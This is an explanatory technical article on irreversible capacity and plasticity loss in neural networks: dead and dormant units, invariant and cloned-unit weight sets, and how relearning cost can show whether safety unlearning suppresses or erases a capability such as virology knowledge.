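# Irreversible loss of capacity in neural network training, and whether safety fine-tuning can permanently remove a capability

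## What a network can lose, and what would make the loss permanent

Irreversible loss of capacity occurs when training leaves part of a neural network, from a single unit to a large block, unable to learn any further. In a milder form, the whole network keeps learning, but more slowly. Developers usually want to avoid both, but safety work gives them a reason to want something similar. A language model that cannot help with dangerous virology is safer than one that only refuses to, provided nobody can easily restore the ability. Whether training can produce such a loss depends on how networks learn and on what "permanent" means.

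A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal. Training sets the weights. A program runs examples through the network, measures the error as a single number, the loss L, and works out for each weight w how much L would change if w rose slightly. That rate of change, ∂L/∂w, is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a little way downhill:

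w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. One such update is a gradient step, and training repeats it many thousands of times. Under this rule a weight whose gradient is zero on every example never moves, however long training lasts.

Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large and general body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Safety fine-tuning uses examples that teach the model to refuse or avoid harmful behaviour. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. One simple unlearning method, gradient ascent, flips the sign in the formula above, so each step makes the model worse at the material it should lose.

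The word "unlearning" also has a stricter meaning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve it for deleting a precisely specified part of the training data, the forget set, so that the resulting model is statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. By their standard, lowering a model's score on questions about biological weapons is suppression of a capability, even if developers call it unlearning. Safety researchers mostly use the looser sense because they care about what a model can do, and a capability such as knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't correspond neatly to any list of documents. The strict definition is still useful to them because any test of removal needs its point of comparison, a model that never saw the material.

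### Forgetting, lost capacity and lost plasticity

Forgetting is the loss of a capability, meaning something the model can do when asked. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs and then trains only on trucks and ships. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes two ways it can lose the ability to tell cats from dogs. The gradients can conflict, so that a step that lowers the error on trucks raises it on cats. The boundaries between classes in the final layer can also drift towards the new classes and distort the old ones. Unlearning is an attempt to cause this kind of loss on purpose.

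A network's capacity is how much of it further training can still use. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) describe two networks that both output zero for every input. In the first, the hidden units work normally, but the final layer multiplies their signals by zero. A gradient step changes those final weights at once, so the network adapts easily to a new task. In the second, the hidden units output zero on every input (such units are "dead"), so no gradient reaches the weights that feed them and the network is stuck. Whole blocks can similarly drop out of use. In expert collapse, for example, a model with many specialised sub-networks sends nearly all its inputs to a few of them.

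Plasticity is how well a network learns new material within a fixed training budget. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, for up to 48 rounds. After each round they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and recorded how fast its error fell. The original was never trained on Vietnamese, so each test repeated the same task on a network with more prior training. Eventually the copies began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. In the smallest models, this decline began right after the first round.

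*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes forgetting, which eliminates useful information, from loss of plasticity, which is an inability to take in new information. These losses can occur separately, so a model can forget French and still learn Vietnamese quickly.

The line between capacity and plasticity is less tidy, and the literature does not help. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) lists eight names under which researchers have described declines in the ability to learn, among them primacy bias, critical learning periods and capacity loss, and *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, finds no unified definition. The measure that Lyle and her co-authors propose shows where the line runs. Start from the network's current weights θ₀, draw a target function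 f at random, train towards f with a given optimiser and a set number of steps to reach new weights θ′, and record the error that remains:

C = average over f and x of (g(x; θ′) − f(x))²

Here g(x; θ′) is the network's output on input x after training, and a larger C means a worse network. Lyle and colleagues leave the training budget open, so what C measures depends on the budget chosen. With a short budget, C reflects slow learning, which is a loss of plasticity. If the budget is long enough that speed stops mattering, C reflects targets that training cannot reach at all, which is a loss of capacity.

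These losses shrink the range of weight settings that training can reach from the current weights. They don't change the architecture, which is the arrangement of units and connections. The earlier weights that had the capability are still a possible setting, so the network can represent everything it could before.

The outputs do not reveal that range. In the pair of all-zero networks, identical outputs hide a blockage. Matching outputs can also hide leftover knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model that knew Korean until its outputs matched those of an "oracle", a model with no Korean in its training data. The trained model still relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it.

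### Three senses of "permanent"

Someone who calls a loss permanent may be making any of three claims.

- *Permanent in practice*: ordinary further training does not undo the loss.
- *Permanent under gradient training*: no gradient training that starts from these weights undoes it, with any data and for any length of time.
- *Permanent in cost*: nothing undoes it more cheaply than training a new model.

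Most unlearning experiments test whether a loss is permanent in practice. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) call forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning brings the model's score on the forgotten material almost back to its original level, and irreversible if a large gap remains. They match the amount of fine-tuning data to the size of the forget set and withhold the original pretraining text. This protocol is sensible, but it can only show that a loss is irreversible within those limits, and an adversary who trained for longer might reverse it. In their tests, fine-tuning on the forgotten material restored performance fastest, but other text from the same domain and unrelated text also worked.

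Showing that a loss is permanent under gradient training requires a proof, because however many attempts to reverse it have failed, the next might succeed. Such proofs exist for certain sets of weight settings, called invariant sets, that gradient steps cannot leave. The proofs cover only gradient steps, and anyone who has the weights can also edit them directly. For example, they can reinitialise a dead unit by overwriting its weights with new random values, after which gradients can flow through it again.

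The repaired unit can learn, but it knows nothing. Whatever it used to contribute, the network has to learn over again, and the price depends on how much of the network needed repair. Lee and his co-authors use a formula that works as a dial between the two extremes:

θ(new) = (1 − α) · θ(old) + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 and β = 1 the result is an untrained network. Lee and colleagues wanted to destroy leftover knowledge rather than repair damage, but repair involves the same tradeoff. The higher they set α, the more training the model needed to recover the abilities they meant to keep. A handful of dead units therefore takes little training to fix. If the damage runs through most of the weights, fixing it takes about as much training as a new model would, so the loss is permanent in practice even though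 an edit got around the proof.

The reverse is also possible. If we overwrite every weight of a healthy network with random values, ordinary gradient training can restore everything the network knew, but this costs as much as training a new model. So permanence in cost and permanence under gradient training don't imply each other.

An old checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the loss, defeats both. Loading it restores everything and takes no more work than copying a file. Only someone who has the file can do this, so any claim about how much work restoration takes has to specify what the person doing it has. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who has the current weights in full and no earlier version. That assumption fits a model whose developer kept the original private, but not one whose developer published the original before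 the safeguarded version.

### Relearning cost

Relearning is further training that restores a capability that seemed lost, and the amount of data or compute it takes is a common measure for all these claims. The idea goes back at least to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), which counted how many passes through the forgotten data an image classifier needed before its loss on that data fell to a fixed level. Several simple forgetting methods looked successful by error rate, but the classifiers recovered quickly, which suggests that the information had stayed in the weights.

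Chundawat and colleagues turned the raw count of training steps into a ratio, because the count means little without a comparison. They divide the number of steps the unlearned model needs to come within 5 to 10% of the original model's accuracy by the number that a model trained without the forgotten data needs. They allow this margin because unlearned models often regained most of their accuracy in a few steps but took very long to regain the rest.

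If the ratio is well below 1, the loss is suppression, meaning the knowledge is still in the weights and relearning mostly restores access to it. If it is about 1, the loss is erasure, because restoring the capability takes as much training as learning it for the first time. If it is above 1, the treated network needs more training to learn the material than a network that was never trained on it, which suggests that it has lost capacity as well as the knowledge.

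High values can be misleading, though. Chundawat's group obtained ratios above 200 on one image dataset, and traced such anomalies to comparison models that had reached the target within a single pass through the data, which meant dividing by a very small number. Results also depend on what was unlearned. *UNO* (2025) reports that after 50 steps of relearning, image generators that had unlearned a class of handwritten digits recovered less of it than a retrained model did, while generators that had unlearned a facial attribute recovered more. Teaching the model something unrelated can help show whether slow relearning comes from general damage or from an obstacle specific to the removed subject. If the model is slow to learn the unrelated material too, the damage is general.

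The measured amount of training needed to relearn a capability is also only an upper bound, because better data or settings might restore it with less. For this reason, Lee's group tries several learning rates and reports the one that recovers the most.

The comparison model must match the treated one in everything except the capability, so an untrained network is unsuitable. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) shows this with models that learned chess without any training signal on how to reply to a check. Once given that signal, they learned the skill with less than 1% of the tokens an untrained network needed, or 3 to 7.5% counting the steps that restart the optimiser. Comparing them with an untrained network would therefore suggest that they had been hiding the skill, although they had never been taught it. These never-taught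 models still needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had learned the skill and then lost it, so comparing a treated model with a never-taught one exposes suppression.

Suppose a developer tries three ways of removing a language model's knowledge of virology. For comparison, the developer also trains a twin with data filtering, removing all virology from the text before pretraining. The yardstick is the number of tokens of virology text each model then needs to reach 60% on a test.

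| Model (all figures invented) | Tokens to reach 60% | Ratio to the filtered twin | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered twin | 200 million | 1 | baseline |
| Treatment A | 2 million | 0.01 | suppression |
| Treatment B | 190 million | 0.95 | erasure |
| Treatment C | 600 million | 3 | erasure, with capacity lost as well |

All three treated models might score the same on the virology test before any relearning, so the test alone would not separate them.

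Now suppose that a blank network would need 400 billion tokens of mixed text to reach the same 60%, because it has to learn language and general biology on the way. That is about 2,000 times what the filtered twin needs. Treatment B has erased the capability as completely as if the model had never had it, but the loss is far from permanent in terms of the training needed to reverse it, because the rest of what the model knows lets it learn virology from relatively few tokens. Treatment C's ratio is also too low, by a factor of more than 600. To make the loss permanent in this sense, a treatment would have to raise the ratio to about 2,000 without ruining the model for everything else.

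## Units that stop responding

The smallest part of a network that training can disable is a single unit. The units most at risk are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds a constant called the bias to the weighted sum of its inputs, and outputs the total z if it is positive and zero otherwise:

h = max(0, z), where z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The slope of this function is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. At exactly zero the slope is undefined, and software generally uses 0, as Lederer (2021) notes in *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*. The gradient for one incoming weight is a product of three factors:

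∂L/∂wᵢ = ∂L/∂h · slope(z) · xᵢ

If z is negative on an example, the middle factor is zero, so that example doesn't change the weight. It doesn't change the bias either, because the bias gradient is the same except with 1 in place of xᵢ. The outgoing weights also get no gradient, because theirs is proportional to h, which is zero. A unit is therefore dead if its z is negative on every training example, because it receives no gradient from any of them.

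A unit with a single input x between 0 and 1 outputs max(0, z), where z = wx + b. If w = 0.5 and b = 0.1, z runs from 0.1 to 0.6, so the unit responds to every input. If one large training step then lowers b to −1 and, for simplicity, leaves w unchanged, z runs from −1 to −0.5, and the unit is dead because it outputs 0 for every input.

Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. If it multiplies w and b by the same positive factor c, then z becomes c(0.5x − 1), which is negative however small c is. At c = 0.01, for example, z lies between −0.01 and −0.005, much closer to zero but still negative.

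A change in x can revive the unit. In a deep network, x comes from an earlier layer, whose weights may still be changing because other units pass gradients back to them. If x rises to 3, z becomes 0.5 · 3 − 1 = 0.5. The unit responds whenever x is above 2, so it can then learn again. New data could have the same effect, so a unit that is dead on one training set may be alive on another. This is a problem for removing a capability by killing units, because whoever fine-tunes the model later chooses the data.

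### What kills a unit

In *Synaptic Stripping*, Whitaker and Whitley (2023) write that units die perhaps most commonly because of large weight updates, caused by a high learning rate or momentum. Many training runs start with a high learning rate and lower it later, so units die early and stay dead for the rest of the run.

Units with many inputs may be more likely to stop responding. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, points out that one step of Adam, a widely used optimiser, changes each weight by at most about the learning rate. If all the changes push z the same way, z moves by roughly the learning rate times the number of inputs. At a learning rate of 0.0001, that is about 0.3 for a unit with 3,136 inputs and 0.001 for a unit with ten.

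Norton has stronger evidence for another factor, the offset. This is the distance from zero to the centre of a layer's inputs, divided by the inputs' spread. When the inputs form a tight cluster far from zero, a unit with random weights is usually on for all of them or off for all of them. Norton tested this on agents that learn Atari games. The first few layers of each agent's network, called the encoder, had random weights that never changed. Most of a Pong screen is a bright, unchanging background, and the encoder's outputs had a median offset of 27.54, compared with 0.904 for activations inside the language model GPT-2. Only 3 to 6 of the 64 units in the next layer stayed alive. After Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, 59 to 63 stayed alive.

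Biases can also drift downwards gradually. In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on purely random labels, which left nothing to learn. The biases fell steadily until almost no input could activate any hidden unit. They also proved that even in a simple network without biases, a large learning rate kills every hidden unit, while a small one leaves many of them active.

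The randomness of training can also deactivate units permanently. Each step uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the weights jitter. This jitter can move a live unit into the inactive region, where the gradient vanishes and the jitter stops, so the unit cannot return. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Training on the batch noise alone killed about as many units as normal training, but random noise that also moved the weights of inactive units killed far fewer.

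Depth matters even before training starts. For any given input, a unit with random weights has an even chance of a negative z, so all n units in a layer are silent together with probability 2⁻ⁿ. One silent layer blocks the signal, and the chance that the input gets through k layers is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, prove that the chance that a network starts out alive, with at least some input getting through, lies between that value and a higher one:

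(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ ≤ P(alive) ≤ (1 − 2^(−n²−n))^(k−1)

At a fixed width n, both bounds fall to zero as k grows, so a deep enough network is almost certain to be dead from the start. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) estimated the risk for ten layers from a million random networks per setting. More than 60% were dead at width 3, more than 10% at width 5 and about 1% at width 10. Under Rister and Rubin's lower bound, the risks are at most about 74%, 27% and 1%. By the same bound, 14 units per layer are enough to give a network of 100 layers a 99% chance of starting alive. Language models have hundreds or thousands of units per layer, so they don't die this way.

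### Whether dead units come back

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues followed an image classifier with 3,904 units through training. The number of inactive units jumped early, and very few recovered. Their explanation, which matches the worked example, is that a unit in the inactive region cannot move itself, so it recovers only if the region's boundary shifts.

In a language model, the boundary shifts more often. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer model with 32,768 ReLUs per layer. They counted a unit as on if it responded to at least one of the 8,192 tokens in a batch. In the last layer, 12.5% of the units were off in the first batch, and nearly all of them later turned on. In the first layer, 3% were off at the start and almost none of those turned on, while 84% of all units turned off during training.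 Wild and Anderson suggest that more units can revive in later layers because more is changing in the layers below. Some of these units may never have been dead, since a unit that responds to one token in a million will look dead in most batches.

Inactive units may well start responding again early in training, but later they seem not to. At step 50,000 of a million, Wild and Anderson forced every unit that was then off, about 30% of the total, to stay at zero for the rest of training. The model ended up just as accurate, but performance collapsed when they silenced the same share of units at random. This suggests that the inactive units had in effect dropped out by 5% of the way through training.

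Almost nothing beneath a unit can change in a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a language model's activations as a sum of a few learned features while the language model itself stays fixed. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes two ways for a feature to die. Some features are never among the k strongest, which are the only ones the autoencoder keeps for each input. These revived within about 200,000 steps, as the live features weakened enough for them to rank among the k strongest. Others had a negative z on every input, and when the experimenters also froze the autoencoder's bias, those features never revived.

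A penalty on the weights can also move a dead unit's weights without a gradient from the task. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) adds one that pushes the weight vectors of a layer's units towards right angles with one another. As the live units' vectors move, the penalty rotates those of the dead units, which can bring their z above zero. Weight decay cannot rotate a vector because it changes only the length. The rotation is not guaranteed to revive a unit, and it may fail if every unit in the layer is dead.

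Whitaker and Whitley use a cruder method, deleting the most negative tenth of every dead unit's incoming weights after each pass through the data. In a network with four layers of 1,024 units, this cut the number of dead units from 2,610 to 53. Accuracy on a standard image test barely changed, going from 55.0% to 54.7%. Lederer had called the practical importance of dying ReLUs unclear, and this result supports that doubt for a network that trains on one fixed task.

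### Dormant units and ReDo

A dead unit is the extreme case of a unit that rarely responds. In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) analyse a single ReLU that responds to a fraction p of its inputs. Near the end of training, most components of its remaining error are multiplied by about 1 − ηp at each step, where η is the learning rate. A unit that responds to 5% of inputs therefore needs about ten times as many steps to reduce these components by the same proportion as one that responds to half of them.

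Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure that covers nearly silent units as well as dead ones. It divides a unit's average activity by the average for its layer:

sᵢ = E|hᵢ(x)| / [(1/H) · Σₖ E|hₖ(x)|]

Here H is the number of units in the layer and E is the average over inputs. A unit is τ-dormant if its score is at most a chosen threshold τ. If four units have average activities of 2, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the layer average is 1, so each unit's score equals its average activity. At τ = 0.1, only the last unit is dormant. At τ = 0, no unit is dormant, because all four have some activity. The score is relative to the layer average, so a unit can become dormant just because others in its layer have become more active.

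The study mainly concerned DQN, a 2015 algorithm that learns to play Atari games by estimating how much reward each action will bring. DQN computes its training targets from its own estimates, so the targets keep moving. The share of dormant units rose throughout training. To find the cause, Sokar and colleagues trained image classifiers and shuffled the labels from time to time. Dormancy fell when the labels stayed fixed but jumped at each shuffle. Dormancy also rose when DQN learned from a fixed set of recorded games, so changing inputs were not the main cause. Once dormant, units mostly stayed dormant, and deleting them during training did not change the scores. But a network with many dormant units did worse than a fresh network at learning to imitate a strong player.

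The remedy, ReDo (for "recycling dormant neurons"), checks every unit at regular intervals. It reinitialises the incoming weights of each dormant unit and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The recycled unit therefore passes nothing to the next layer at first, and the network's outputs barely change.

Sokar and colleagues tested ReDo on 17 games with five runs each, using τ = 0.1 and 10 million frames of play. They varied the number of gradient steps per step of play from the default of 0.25 to 2. Ordinary DQN collapsed at the higher settings, while DQN with ReDo improved. At one gradient step per step of play, ReDo also beat weight decay and periodic resets of the second-to-last layer. Recycling randomly chosen units, or the most active ones, ruined performance. Making the network two or four times wider left the share of dormant units about the same.

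Later work makes the count look less informative. One of Norton's earlier Pong agents finished at +18.8, on a scale from −21 to +21, with only three of 64 units live. In the game Breakout, Norton divided one layer's learning rate by 49, which kept 36 to 46 units alive instead of 9 to 26, but the agents scored lower. The lower learning rate may have contributed to the lower scores, because it can slow learning by itself.

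### Quiet units in language models

Many recent language models replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU or SiLU. SiLU, also known as Swish, is z / (1 + e^(−z)). Its slope is exactly zero at only one value, near z = −1.28. In the worked example, where z lies between −1 and −0.5, the slope is between 0.07 and 0.26, so every input still changes the weights and the unit can recover even if earlier layers stay the same. At z = −10 the slope is about −0.0004, so the unit outputs almost zero and learns very slowly, but its weights still change, unlike those of a dead ReLU.

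For *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a model with 1.5 billion weights, one with ReLUs and one with SiLU. In the ReLU version, an average of 911 of the 5,632 units in a layer gave a non-zero output for a given token, compared with all 5,632 in the SiLU version.

Smooth units can still drop out of use. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained a GELU language model with 30 million weights, using Adam with the weight decay added to the gradient. About half of the units in the first two of its six blocks ended up nearly unused. Their outgoing weights shrank first, so they stopped affecting the rest of the network while they could still respond. With AdamW, a common variant that applies the decay separately from the gradient, fewer than 1% of all units were nearly unused and the model reached a lower error. Hernandez-Garcia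 and colleagues also saw dormant units build up in some of their multilingual models, in one case to over 95% of a layer.

Counts of fully silent units come mostly from models with ReLUs. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion weights. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the units never responded to a sample of over 20 million tokens of varied text. All the silent units were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Voita and colleagues caution that some may respond only to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Such a unit is not dead, and fine-tuning on text that contains its pattern would give it a gradient.

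Cetin's group found that over 30% of units were dead in a ReLU model trained with a penalty on activity to reduce the computation needed to run it. They counted a unit as dead if it output zero for a whole training step of about a million tokens. Most of these units died within the first 1,000 steps. Mixing a little random noise into their incoming weights after every step nearly eliminated dead units, but average accuracy on seven tests rose only from 46.2% to 46.6%. The model without the penalty scored 46.4%.

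There is less evidence on fine-tuning. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compared eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families, including general models and versions fine-tuned for medicine, as they processed medical documents. Within each family, the share of active units in each layer was about the same before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore caused no large net loss or recovery of active units. But some units could have fallen silent while others revived, so these figures don't show whether individual silent units become active again.

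## Weight settings that gradient descent cannot leave

A dead ReLU can recover if new data, or changes in the layers before it, make its z positive again, but gradient descent cannot leave certain other weight settings whatever the data. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, call a set of weight settings invariant if training that starts inside the set stays inside it for every learning rate, batch size and choice of batches. Some invariant sets are uninteresting, such as the set of all possible settings, or any single setting that fits every training example perfectly, which may stop being invariant if the data change. The sets that matter here are invariant for any data because of how the units connect.

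### Zero units and identical units

Consider a unit with incoming weights wᵢ, a bias b, and an outgoing weight vₖ to each unit k in the next layer. It outputs h = σ(z), where z = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b and σ is the activation function. Let δₖ be the rate at which the loss changes as the total input to unit k rises. The gradients are then:

∂L/∂vₖ = δₖ · h

∂L/∂wᵢ = (Σₖ δₖvₖ) · σ′(z) · xᵢ

Suppose the unit's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias are all zero. Then z = 0 and h = σ(0), which is 0 for ReLU, tanh, GELU and SiLU. The outgoing weights get no gradient because h = 0, and the incoming weights and bias get none because every vₖ is 0. This holds for all inputs and all values of δₖ, so no training example changes the unit's weights or bias. It holds even for smooth functions such as SiLU, which otherwise let a quiet unit keep learning slowly. ReDo, a method for recycling dormant units, also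 sets the outgoing weights to zero, but it gives the incoming weights random values, so h is non-zero on some inputs and the outgoing weights can change.

Suppose two units p and q in the same layer have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. They then have the same z and h on every example, so the formulas give them the same gradients. Every step therefore changes both equally and leaves them identical. The pair can still learn, but only as a single unit would.

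For example, suppose two ReLUs each have an incoming weight of 0.5, an outgoing weight of 0.4 and no bias. On an input of 1, the network outputs 2 · 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.4. If the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, δ = −0.6. Each outgoing weight then has a gradient of −0.3, and each incoming weight has a gradient of −0.24. With a learning rate of 0.1, both incoming weights become 0.524 and both outgoing weights become 0.43, so the units remain identical. If the outgoing weights had been 0.4 and 0.3, the incoming gradients would have been −0.26 and −0.195, and the units would have separated in one step even though their incoming weights started equal.

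Symmetry prevents gradient descent from leaving some weight settings. Swapping two units p and q in the same layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so if their weights are equal, they receive equal gradients and stay equal. Every pair of units in a layer has an invariant set of this kind, and every unit has one where its weights are all zero. A network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units each has 10,000 zero-unit sets and nearly 5 million identical-pair sets.

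Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, put limits on how fast two units can approach each other or separate. Let d be the distance between the weights of two interchangeable units before a gradient step and d′ the distance after it. Then

(1 − ηK) · d ≤ d′ ≤ (1 + ηK) · d

where η is the learning rate and K bounds how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. If d = 0, then d′ = 0, so identical units never separate at any learning rate. Yang and colleagues show that this also holds for Adam, provided that the running averages it keeps for the two units match. If η is below 1/K, units that differ can never become exactly identical. Above 1/K they can, and training often gets there, because gradient descent tends to move into regions where K is about 2/η.

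If the gap d is exactly zero, it stays at zero, but the upper limit allows even a tiny gap to grow quickly. With ηK = 0.5, 46 steps would be enough under this limit for a gap of one hundred-millionth to grow to 1.

### How noise pulls a network in

A network with random starting weights begins outside all of these sets. Chen and colleagues explain why training may still move it towards one, even when the average gradient points away. The noise from random batches shrinks near an invariant set, because two nearly identical units get nearly identical gradients on every batch. This makes the noise roughly proportional to the distance from the set, which pulls the weights towards it.

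A model with one dimension shows how. Let θ be the distance from the set, m the rate at which the average gradient makes it grow, and s the strength of the noise:

dθ = mθ dt + sθ dB

Here dt is a short stretch of time and dB is a random push that averages zero. As a rough version with m = 0.02 and s = 0.3, suppose each step multiplies θ by 1.32 or 0.72, with equal chances. The average factor is 1.02, so the expected distance grows by 2% a step. But one step of each kind multiplies θ by 1.32 · 0.72 = 0.95, a loss of 5% over two steps. In most runs θ shrinks, but in a few it grows so large that the average still rises.

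The exact calculation uses the logarithm of θ, which drifts at the rate

m − s²/2 = 0.02 − 0.045 = −0.025

The distance therefore collapses towards zero whenever m is less than s²/2. In this example, the average distance after 100 units of time is 7.4 times the starting value, but the median is 8% of it. The distance is greater than its starting value in about one run in five after 100 units, and in fewer than one in 200 after 1,000 units.

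In real training, s² is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so lowering the learning rate can turn attraction into repulsion. If the learning rate in the example drops tenfold, s²/2 falls to 0.0045 and the logarithm of θ grows at 0.0155. To reach a distance of 0.1, a typical run needs about 150 units of time if it starts at 0.01, but about 740 if it starts at one millionth. A network trained for a long time at a high learning rate can therefore seem stuck long after the trap has stopped attracting it.

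Chen's group also worked out the condition for a very small network, w₂σ(w₁x), that trains on labels with random noise of size ζ. Both weights collapse to zero if

σ′(0) · ηζ²/2 > |Σxy| / Σx²

The right-hand side measures how strongly the inputs x predict the labels y. A unit is therefore most at risk when the pattern it could learn is weak compared with the noise.

For larger networks, the evidence is experimental. Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images. In many layers, they found large clusters of units with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct units, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that smaller batches strengthen the collapse, but changing the batch size gave no simple pattern.

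Losing distinct units seemed to help with the task. Accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps at a high learning rate, but classifiers kept at that rate for longer had fewer distinct units and were more accurate once the rate was lowered. However, units were counted as identical if their weights differed by up to about 10% of their size, so a network could be close to many invariant sets without being in any of them.

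### Frozen and cloned units

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) contains the broadest theorem on such traps. It describes two kinds of flat region in the space of weight settings, which it calls manifolds, and proves that gradient steps stay within them. Flatness matters because a gradient step moves in a straight line, so a step that starts out along a curved surface could leave it.

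In a frozen-unit manifold, some units have an activation slope of zero on every input, so their incoming weights get no gradient and stay fixed. Dead ReLUs are the main example. A tanh unit with very large weights comes close, but its slope never reaches exactly zero. The proof assumes that the units stay frozen on every input they receive, so a dead ReLU can still revive if a new input activates it.

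The cloned-unit manifold needs no assumption about the data. It includes units that behave identically even if their individual weights differ. Suppose that units A and B give the same output h. A connects to C with weight 0.3 and to D with weight 0.1, while B connects to C with 0.1 and to D with 0.3. C and D both receive 0.4h, so they give the same output too. If C and D also have the same effect on the loss, with error signal δ, then A and B each get back 0.4δ. All four weights have the same gradient, hδ, so a step that lowers one of them by 0.05 lowers them all by 0.05. C and D then both receive 0.3h, and the units remain clones although their weights still differ.

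In general, Joudaki and colleagues divide the units into blocks. For each pair of connected blocks, they require every unit in the sending block to have the same total weight going to the receiving block, and every unit in the receiving block to have the same total weight coming from the sending block. All the weights between the two blocks then get the same gradient, so each training step preserves both equalities. The result extends to convolutional networks and to transformers, the architecture behind language models, as long as the layers' blocks match where they connect.

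Joudaki's group tested the theorem by building clones into a network. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the data, then doubled its width by copying every unit and rescaling the weights so that the copies gave the same activations as the originals. They trained the enlarged network for another 500 passes, alongside the original for comparison. The enlarged network had roughly four times as many weights, but if the theorem is right, gradient descent had no more freedom to change it than to change the original.

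To see whether the copies stayed together, the researchers measured how much of the variation in each unit's activity could be explained by the average of its block, with a score of 1 for perfect clones. In a plain network with five hidden layers, the score stayed at 1 under ordinary gradient descent, and the enlarged network followed the same path as the small one. The units also remained clones under Adam, although the enlarged network followed a different path. Clones also persisted in a vision transformer, a transformer that classifies images. Normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range, were not enough to separate established clones.

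### Whether useful training leads into the traps

Joudaki and colleagues go further, claiming that the compression that helps a network with its present task also leads it towards these manifolds. Late in training, a classifier's last hidden layer often responds in almost the same way to every image of a given class. This helps the network tell the classes apart, but it leaves hundreds of units carrying only a few independent signals.

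They count those signals with an effective rank. If Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the activities of units i and j, and there are n units, then

effective rank = n² / Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

For two uncorrelated units this gives 4/2 = 2, and for two perfectly correlated units 4/4 = 1. Assuming that the inputs to the units follow a bell curve, Joudaki and colleagues prove that a nonlinear activation function multiplies the effective rank by at least

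1 + γ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²(1 − Cᵢⱼ²) / Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

where γ is a positive number that depends on the function. The sum on top is zero only if every pair of units has a correlation of 0, 1 or −1. So if the rank stops rising from layer to layer, the units must be either unrelated or copies of one another, up to a change of sign. A more negative bias raises γ for a ReLU, but it also turns the unit off for more inputs. Training that favours diverse signals therefore pushes units towards freezing, while compression pushes them towards cloning.

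The theorem describes what one layer does to correlations, but extending it to what training does over time relies on an argument, not a proof. Low rank alone also does not trap gradient descent, because 500 units can each carry a different mixture of ten signals, so that no two units are identical.

To support the argument, Joudaki's group trained networks on 40 image tasks in a row, each with five new classes. The share of dead or duplicate units rose as accuracy on the training data fell. But the group counted two units as duplicates if their activity had a cosine similarity above 0.95, and such pairs, like the near-identical units in Chen's classifiers, are only close to the manifold. The experiment also can't separate cause from effect, since units may become duplicates because learning is going badly.

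*Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) suggests that distinct units can disappear in groups. The paper studies nested symmetry, in which the units within a group are interchangeable and so are whole groups. It compares a binary tree of 32 units, with pairs inside larger pairs, to a flat layer of the same units. In the tree, two halves that had each merged into a single cluster could merge with each other in one event, and all 32 units ended up as one cluster in 47% of runs. In the flat layer, units joined clusters one at a time, and the process stopped at two clusters.

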